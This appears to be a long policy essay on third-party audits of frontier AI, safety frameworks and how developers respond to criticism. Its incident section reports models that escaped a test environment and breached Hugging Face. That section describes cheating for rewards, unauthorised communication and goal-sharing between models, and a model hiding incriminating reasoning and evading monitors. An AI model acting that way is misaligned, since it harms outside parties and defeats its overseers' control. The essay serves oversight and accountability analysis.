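The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, gives three purposes for outside tests in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders can confirm the company's own work, challenge it with different methods, or supply skills and staff that the company lacks. Only the first two check the company's claims, so hiring an outside biologist to design a test is useful but shouldn't count as an audit.

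OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a test must suit the claim it is meant to support. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and tracks its progress. To measure the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest realistic harness. To compare two models, they should keep the conditions the same or choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as strongly as the relevant adversary could.

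OpenAI gives examples of tests that underestimated and overestimated what models can do. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens (units of text) instead of 10 million on a set of cyber tasks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The score at the lower budget would have understated what a patient attacker could achieve. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

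An auditor who ignored this advice would produce misleading results. But OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in its own Codex software. A company that helps define a valid test can more easily dismiss a bad result as invalid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to write them down with the criteria for success before seeing any results. The company could then object to a method before either side knows whom it will favour.

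### Confidentiality and the right to publish

OpenAI thinks future standards should require test reports to describe the system tested, the budget, the methods and the checks for misleading results, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if that would reveal trade secrets or sensitive techniques.

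Companies have good reason to worry about giving outside auditors access to confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk without withholding documents by vetting auditors, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The greater danger is that a company will use confidentiality as a reason to withhold embarrassing information, since outsiders can't check whether what it withholds is confidential or just embarrassing.

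Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. Financial auditing also has a useful rule that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of merely noting the gap. This would discourage the company from withholding documents.

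Even a short public summary should state the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusion. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for AAL-1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", which means the auditors used the company's ordinary interface for software developers. A company that advertised the same result as "independently audited" would be telling the truth, but many readers would assume far more checking than took place.

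### When an audit expires

An audit of an AI system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model version, safety settings and products it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. They would review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, and releases and serious incidents as they happen. They would also use software to monitor the system continuously for changes in behavior.

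It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should end its audit certificate. If every adjustment to a classifier did, the certificate would rarely be valid for long, but if only a new model did, engineers could weaken the classifier and keep the certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Until then, an auditor could at least publish the range of settings over which its conclusion holds, and the company could report when its settings move outside that range.

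### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

Larger firms could help, but they lack specialist knowledge of AI. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of possible reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms scored high on compliance work, risk management and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Organisations like METR had high AI expertise but no experience of formal compliance reviews. The obvious solution is to combine the two, provided one firm takes responsibility for the verdict so that they can't blame each other for a missed problem.

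The shortage also makes independence harder. In other industries, a common test of independence is whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audits only frontier AI companies could easily exceed that share because there are so few such companies. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them. That is a sensible compromise for now, though it would be odd in a mature profession.

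Requiring audits would create demand for auditors, but requiring them before there are enough auditors encourages cheap, superficial work. Gujarat had mandatory audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and auditors had responded by selling reports for less than it cost to take the pollution readings.

### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

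California and New York rely on disclosure instead. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy and says that the state still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires an annual independent audit to check whether a company's published account is accurate.

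The Illinois audits will be more useful if they check more than compliance. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few detailed safety standards and generally require only that a company have a policy. A developer with a weak policy can therefore get a clean report from an auditor just by following it. Yearly audits will also be too infrequent to cover each new model before release.

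In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act agree to independent outside evaluation of their models, including after release. Signing is voluntary, but the authorities presume that developers who sign comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The duty depends on whether the developer can find qualified evaluators, so while evaluators are scarce, a company may be able to sign the code and still release a model that no outsider has examined.

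## When a tested framework fails in operation

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been assessing its models under a safety framework. Red-teamers and auditors try to find weaknesses before they cause damage, but the weakness in this case caused damage first, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI promised in the framework with what happened.

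### Signs that staff missed

An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after an internal service failed. The team closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the models had found other ways out. The leaders handling the July incident had not understood how significant the earlier signs were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

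Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence of its involvement on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It explained both decisions on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not been running its closest monitoring on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because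 the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Constantin also reports that, according to OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In its own post, OpenAI says more mildly that it needs "a broader approach" that builds on the framework and goes beyond it, and promises to "evolve" the document.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

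The rewritten framework had apparently still not appeared by early December. The latest version is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes practices rather than a new framework. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers loss of control and incident response, but it predates the break-in.

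The text of the Preparedness Framework therefore hasn't changed since July. OpenAI has changed a great deal in practice, but it could relax most of those changes without amending the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* was right to say in August that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent.

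### Which claims the failure refuted

The break-in clearly disproved the claim that the controls around the test environment would resist the models inside it. It is much weaker evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, because the company had reduced the safeguards in these tests to measure the models' full abilities. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, but the company was testing them against an attack it already understood.

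Earlier jailbreak tests weren't necessarily wrong either. They measured how well the safeguards stopped people from misusing a model, but in July the models attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, so even perfect results on those tests would not have predicted the attack.

The harm was much less severe than the harm the framework is meant to prevent, so the incident doesn't prove that residual risk was above the limit, but it should change estimates of that risk. For example, using invented numbers, an observer might have thought there was a 90% chance that such break-ins happen once in 100 years of operation and a 10% chance that they happen once in two years. After one break-in within the first year, the observer should think the higher rate is about 81% likely.

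Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether the unreleased model was at Critical, the only level that requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in, at High. If the unreleased model was also at High, the break-in could have happened even though OpenAI followed its rules, which would mean the rules were inadequate. If it was really at Critical, the framework had a suitable rule, but OpenAI's assessment failed to trigger it.

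The second possibility has some support. A model can qualify as Critical if it carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Hugging Face may or may not count as well defended, but Pachocki's admission suggests OpenAI's assessment was at least too low.

The claim that the framework was adequate is now the hardest to defend, since OpenAI itself decided that it needed something broader. Critics had anticipated part of the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the direction of the proposed safeguards against them inadequate. It also criticized the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

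The capability threshold did work for Astra. OpenAI slowed development, as the framework required, without waiting for proof that the model was at Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the decision came 17 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, when continuing as normal would have been very hard to defend. It is less certain that the same rule would have slowed the company in June.

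### Five tests for a revision

After a failure, a revised framework deserves more trust than the old one if:

- it names the cause
- it covers the whole class of failure and not just the instance
- it makes the next failure easier to detect
- people who didn't design it have retested it
- it says what would trigger a halt.

Until the new framework appears, readers can apply these tests only to the changes OpenAI has announced.

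OpenAI names the technical causes well. It identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment.

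OpenAI has said less about the organisational cause than about the technical ones. In August it was still reviewing why its staff responded to the early signs as they did. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and governance structures the industry should adopt. The organisational cause matters at least as much as the technical ones, because better monitoring would not have helped in June if the people who received the alert had still let the evaluation continue.

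The repair in early July fixed only the specific weaknesses staff had found, and the models got around it within days. The August changes are much broader, with closer monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The framework's text still has a gap for models below Critical. OpenAI's September guidelines would close much of that gap by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but the company describes the guidelines as early practices that it expects to change.

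In July, OpenAI took about a week to connect its models to the break-in. It now monitors far more of its internal work and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up something concerning. But it also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

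OpenAI ran the first retests, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident to check whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra is less prone to that behaviour, but weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

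METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the incident in August, but they were explaining the failure, not testing the repair. A three-week outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, tested part of the repair and found several new weaknesses. By then OpenAI had restarted its large training run and released Astra. Outsiders should be able to test more of the changes through the embedded assessments that began to take shape in November. OpenAI was also planning a security exercise that month with an outside firm, Cathedral, whose researchers would, in OpenAI's words, "challenge our defenses".

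OpenAI is weakest on specifying what would trigger a halt. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't quickly show that a serious alert is false, which is a useful rule for a single run. But the two-week training pause seems to have been decided at the time, with no published rule for when to start or end it. According to METR, safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards. The events of July showed the need for a trigger based on incidents as well. For example, OpenAI could commit to stopping all similar tests whenever a model gains unauthorised access to outside systems, until a named official approves a restart.

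OpenAI's leaders have instead been asking for limits on the whole industry. In November, Pachocki proposed limits on development that would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive and president wrote that developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Shared limits might do more good than one company's rule, but they depend on rivals agreeing. OpenAI could write a trigger into its own framework without waiting for its rivals.

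### Moving the threshold instead

A company whose model has crossed a threshold has a much easier option, which is to move the threshold. Suppose OpenAI changed its definition of Critical so that a model had to defeat "nearly all" well-protected systems rather than "many", and adjusted the rest of the definition to match. Astra might then drop back to High, where the framework requires less, although the model would be just as dangerous. This revision would fail all five tests, and it would give outsiders no repair to retest.

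OpenAI classified Astra on 1 September using the same definition it had published on 7 August, when it was still unsure of the result.

Moving a threshold is sometimes justified. For instance, the same ability might do less damage if defenders had become much better at finding and fixing flaws. The company should then publish its evidence about the defenders and explain why it would have moved the threshold even if none of its models had been close to it. Readers of the next Preparedness Framework should first compare its definition of Critical with the current one.

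### What months without an incident show

Time without another known break-in at OpenAI is some evidence that the repairs worked, and that conclusion will become easier to draw as time passes, but the evidence is usually weaker than it seems.

If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the rule of three gives an upper limit. When a developer has no known incidents over t years and would detect a share d of them, the 95% upper limit is about 3/(d × t) incidents a year. For six quiet months, the limits are:

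| Share of incidents detected | Upper limit per year, if all six months count | If only the latest two months count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 18 |
| Half | 12 | 36 |
| One in five | 30 | 90 |

The true rate could be far below these limits. But six months without a detected incident can't by themselves rule out a rate of one every two months, even with perfect detection.

Detection was far from perfect in 2026. Models at OpenAI had been escaping their test environments for about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, while outsiders would have seen a clean record. Other companies' records may have been no more reliable. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to reports from the same summer that Anthropic's Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, and that Meta had disclosed an incident. If Anthropic and Meta found these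 incidents only because they had started looking harder, their earlier lack of reported incidents was very weak evidence that their safeguards worked.

A company may also know about incidents that the public does not. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released.

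The right-hand column of the table matters because the models keep changing. In the nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a new GPT-6.1 Terra and a specialised GPT-6 Cyber. The staff, monitoring and isolated test environments largely carry over when the models change, so counting only the time since the latest change is too strict. But if the newer models are better at getting around those controls, counting the whole period is too generous.

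Developers can learn more from minor misbehaviour, which is much more common than a break-in. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but it is harder to monitor, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs to know how much its monitors miss. It could have outsiders plant known misbehaviour in the logs, or run a model trained to misbehave, and then publish the share of cases that staff catch and act on. If they caught 18 of 20 planted cases, a period with no detected incidents would be much more reassuring, at least for misbehaviour of that kind. The developer could also publish its near misses. OpenAI would have had at least two to report before the break-in: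 the models' internet access in May and the alert on 27 June.

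## Public criticism and how developers respond to it

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how AI developers responded to 449 third-party evaluation reports. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, they found little public evidence that developers consistently act on what outsiders discover.

### How often companies report a response

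The reports came from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Casper and colleagues narrowed down the findings in stages:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

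To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Companies therefore can't easily dismiss these findings as irrelevant to the risks they promised to manage. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings (86%).

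A company that fixed a flaw without announcing it would count as not having responded, and one that fixed several flaws and thanked its testers in general terms might too. OpenAI, for example, has said that some of the UK institute's vulnerability reports led to fixes, but outsiders can't match each fix to a report. Companies have some good reasons to say little. A detailed account of a fix could help attackers, and some findings are wrong or concern a model that the company has already replaced.

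Companies documented a response to 14% of the findings, but they may have acted on more. If they documented half of their actions, they acted on 28% of the findings. They could have acted on every finding and documented about one response in seven. The study is therefore good evidence that companies rarely document a response to findings, but weak evidence about how often they ignore them. It also relied on judgements about which responses were proportionate, and other researchers might have judged differently.

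Outsiders can't count a flaw as fixed if the developer doesn't document the repair. Governments have done little to make companies respond to criticism. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where established bodies oversee companies, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing flaws and verifying the repairs.

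Even a simple rule would help, such as giving developers 90 days to say whether they have fixed a serious flaw, dispute it or accept the risk. Silence would then breach the rule, and readers would no longer have to guess what it meant.

### Two sets of scores

Critics also grade companies, which makes the companies easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave 780 scores across twelve companies' frameworks. For each score, they published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company that disagrees can point to any passage it thinks they misread.

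Some parts of the frameworks were much further behind the best existing practice than others:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for adopting the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. Companies therefore have less excuse for scoring low on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

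The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, bug bounties, whistleblowing policies and military use. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the results were:

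| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index has several weaknesses. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Two of the indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which are weak evidence of whether its safeguards work. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the edition that added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so part of the drop may come from the new indicators rather than worse behaviour.

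Anthropic came first in both assessments, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the institute graded frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. Both may therefore reward the same features and miss the same faults.

A larger weakness is that both assessments measure documents better than conduct. SaferAI scored only the commitments in the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute looked at some conduct, but relied mostly on company publications and a survey that only five of the nine companies returned. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and work with outside testers. By then OpenAI's models had been reaching the internet from a test environment, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. The experts could not have known this. Their grade reflected the tests OpenAI had published,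 but the break-in also depended on how staff responded to an alert.

These scores are most useful for finding specific gaps, such as a missing audit function, which a reader can check against the text. The totals are less useful because a gain in one area can offset a loss in another. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added several new procedures but dropped the promise that many readers cared about most.

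### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

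The main changes were:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific controls for each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is low |
| Targets | Safeguards that each capability threshold required | A public roadmap of goals, which the company can change |
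| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert comments | A public external review of some risk reports |

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model (one that could automate or dramatically accelerate research) if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an article on the details of the new policy, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a close competitor has weaker safeguards, which he thinks is the most likely situation.

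The new procedures have some value. GovAI notes that a risk report lets Anthropic say that the industry as a whole is creating unacceptable risk, even if the company decides to proceed. Under the old policy, it would have been awkward to admit this and carry on.

### The charge that Anthropic broke its promises

In the companion article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it.

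Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on whether employees' statements about the policy count as promises. The policy always allowed for revision, and Anthropic replaced the old version through its own procedure instead of violating it. But employees had described the policy in much stronger terms. One critic says that Anthropic staff claimed more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and that some dismissed warnings that the company would have to back down.

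The critic accused Anthropic of misleading people about how firm its commitment was. The accusation came in a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company is responsible for this. The accusation is therefore well supported, even though the policy's text allowed Anthropic to change its mind.

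Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it decided that security at that level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. Even if each explanation is reasonable, the revisions together gave critics grounds to expect that Anthropic would relax other requirements when they became hard to meet.

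The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier pledge.

Mowshowitz also has objections that would apply even if Anthropic had never promised anything. Version 3.0 has no fixed test that a model must pass before release. It no longer covers cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core risk. And where the policy calls for a strong argument, Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong enough. Anthropic partly agrees with this last objection, since it says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree about what a company should promise until third parties can fill that role.

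Mowshowitz goes too far in saying that nothing in version 3.0 is a commitment. An outsider could tell if Anthropic published a risk report late, and a reviewer with access to its records could tell if it skipped a required board approval. But these are commitments about procedure, and a company could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky argues Anthropic's old policy set some targets the company could not reach. People generally understood the policy's higher safety levels to require protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could either pursue projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

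By contrast, the policy worked well when its targets were hard but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy, which also gave many teams a reason to cooperate on installing and maintaining them.

The critic who replied to Karnofsky doubts that this was much of a success and estimates that anyone can jailbreak nearly any model with about ten hours of work. That figure is probably too low for Anthropic's production classifiers, since the volunteers' only serious break took 30 hours. But the critic also argues that ten hours is a tiny part of the time needed to make a biological weapon, and 30 hours is still a tiny part of it.

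Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company would not persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic activated its third safety level in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of novices making weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused would look alarmist and its competitors would gain.

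This is a serious objection to an automatic pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would always fail. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but objects to promising it in advance because those circumstances are so hard to specify. Later events give each side some support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. Anthropic did this without the old commitment, as Karnofsky would have hoped. However, both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and the old commitment was meant to make Anthropic act earlier.

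The third argument concerns the quality of Anthropic's evidence. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable decision. His admission is credible because it doesn't flatter the company, and it is a reason to trust the assessments made under the old policy somewhat less.

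Version 3.0 should reduce this pressure by attaching fewer consequences to admitting that a model is dangerous. But a threshold with few consequences also protects the public less, so honesty about risk would have to lead to safer decisions in some other way. The change also hasn't fully solved the problem. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress, but expressed more doubt in private.

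Karnofsky expects public embarrassment and annoyed managers to keep staff working towards the new roadmap, and thinks realistic goals will motivate them more than impossible ones. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of those goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting projects and writing a report are fairly easy, so this is only slight evidence that the roadmap will work as well as the threat of a pause.

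### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some of the changes met objections to version 3.0 at least partway, but two of the main objections led to no change:

| Issue | Later change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Readers could interpret the automated-research threshold in two ways | In April, Anthropic said it meant a doubling in the rate of progress, not in researchers' productivity | It revised the threshold again in July |
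| It was unclear whether Anthropic might pause in situations the policy didn't list | In April, it said it remained free to pause in any circumstances | It still has no duty to do so |
| The policy required external review only at a very high level of capability | Later in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a review and approve the reviewers | The level at which a review becomes compulsory is still very high |
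| Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough | None | Outside reviewers can disagree but can't stop a release |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone | None | Karnofsky defends the decision on its merits |

Anthropic credits readers' comments for the first two changes. This is direct evidence that public criticism affected the framework, though both changes were easy to make. On its website, the company says neither change significantly altered the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it says the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anyone tracking revisions should compare the two versions of the policy instead of relying on the company's summary.

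The July revision of the same threshold is more important. Anthropic excluded cases where progress was constant or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. The explanation makes sense, but the change narrowed the threshold one week before the assessment date for Anthropic's models in the August risk report. An outside reviewer could have shown readers whether the change mattered by applying both definitions to the same evidence.

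### Enough detail to check a claim

Critics could examine all of version 3.0 because Anthropic had published it, but they can rarely examine test results as closely. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of OpenAI, which said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons and reported the results of four tests. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from those results to its conclusion, or what results would have led it to a different one, so someone who suspects that the conclusion is wrong has nothing specific to dispute.

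A common reporting standard would make such omissions easier to see. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three model reports from the spring of 2025 that were among the most detailed available. They compared each report's description of its chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, to see which parts of their methods the developers left out. This kind of comparison can show whether readers have enough information to judge a developer's claim that its model isn't dangerous, but not whether the claim is true.

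A critic assessing a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would want to know at least how many questions it had, what they covered, how experts scored on them, and whether the model had tools and several attempts. The developer should also say in advance what score would change its decision. Publishing the questions could be dangerous, but a developer can describe how it built the test without revealing its contents, and an outside reviewer can check the unpublished details in private.

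Outsiders often have no results of their own to compare with the company's. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that of 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some of them receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. This doesn't make their results wrong, but it leaves few outside testers who are independent of the industry.

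Some companies publish almost nothing that a critic could check. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests in private, but outsiders can't find mistakes in tests that have no public record.

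More detail won't resolve every criticism. Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, particularly about whether humans could lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and a model that does well on a test may only have learned to do well on that kind of test. Developers can still publish their evidence and reasoning so that others can reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

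### Legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has often broken the company's terms of use to do it. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, and even a small chance of a lawsuit may deter an academic without legal support. Companies then hear about fewer flaws in their models, while criminals keep looking for them regardless of the terms.

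Bug bounties solve part of this problem by giving people permission to attack a system. But the company chooses whom to invite, which questions to test and often what participants may publish. Anthropic invited only about half of the people who applied to its first classifier bounty. Researchers who want to study risks that no bounty covers need a different kind of protection.

A legal safe harbour would guarantee, through a company commitment or a law, that nobody will sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. To qualify, researchers might have to avoid looking at other people's data, report dangerous flaws privately first and give the company a reasonable time to fix them. They would then be free to publish, even if the company disputed their findings. The protection should not depend on the company agreeing that the research was useful, because researchers need it most when the company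 disagrees.

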